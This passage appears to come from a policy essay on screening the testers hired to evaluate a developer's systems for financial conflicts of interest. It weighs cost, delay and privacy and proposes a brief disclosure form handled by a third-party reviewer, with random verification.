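Screening costs less than checking how hard testers work. If a reviewer spends three hours on each of the five candidates at \$150 an hour, screening costs \$2,250. Three testers at \$20,000 each cost \$60,000, and a second team would double that. Planting ten flaws might take an engineer ten days and cost about \$12,000. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a client on a small budget should screen everyone, keep logs, and save second teams and planted flaws for the most dangerous risks. Delay could be a bigger problem than the reviewer's fee,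 since developers often commission tests shortly before a release. A list of testers who have already passed screening would reduce the delay, as long as they updated their declarations before each job.

The more serious objection is privacy. A brokerage statement reveals a tester's wealth and perhaps her debts, and a joint account reveals her husband's too. A developer that sees the statement learns how badly she needs the next contract. She may reasonably refuse to share these records for three weeks' work, and the developer could lose a good tester who had nothing to hide.

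A short form avoids most of this. It can be limited to whether the candidate or her household has any direct stake in this developer and, if so, roughly how much. The third-party reviewer should keep the answers, tell the developer only the decision and any interest it will have to publish, and delete the form after a fixed period. For someone doing a two-hour task through a data-work platform, a few yes-or-no questions should be enough.

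A form can't stop people from lying, but it still catches honest people with a conflict, and they may be the larger group, since people can be biased without noticing. Cain warns that people will go to some trouble to avoid meeting the technical conditions for disclosure, so a \$50,000 threshold could produce a surprising number of \$49,000 holdings. Asking about any direct stake, whatever its size, leaves less room for this. The contract could also require a tester to repay her fee for a false answer, and let the reviewer ask a small random sample of testers for a broker's letter that confirms only whether they hold the developer's shares.
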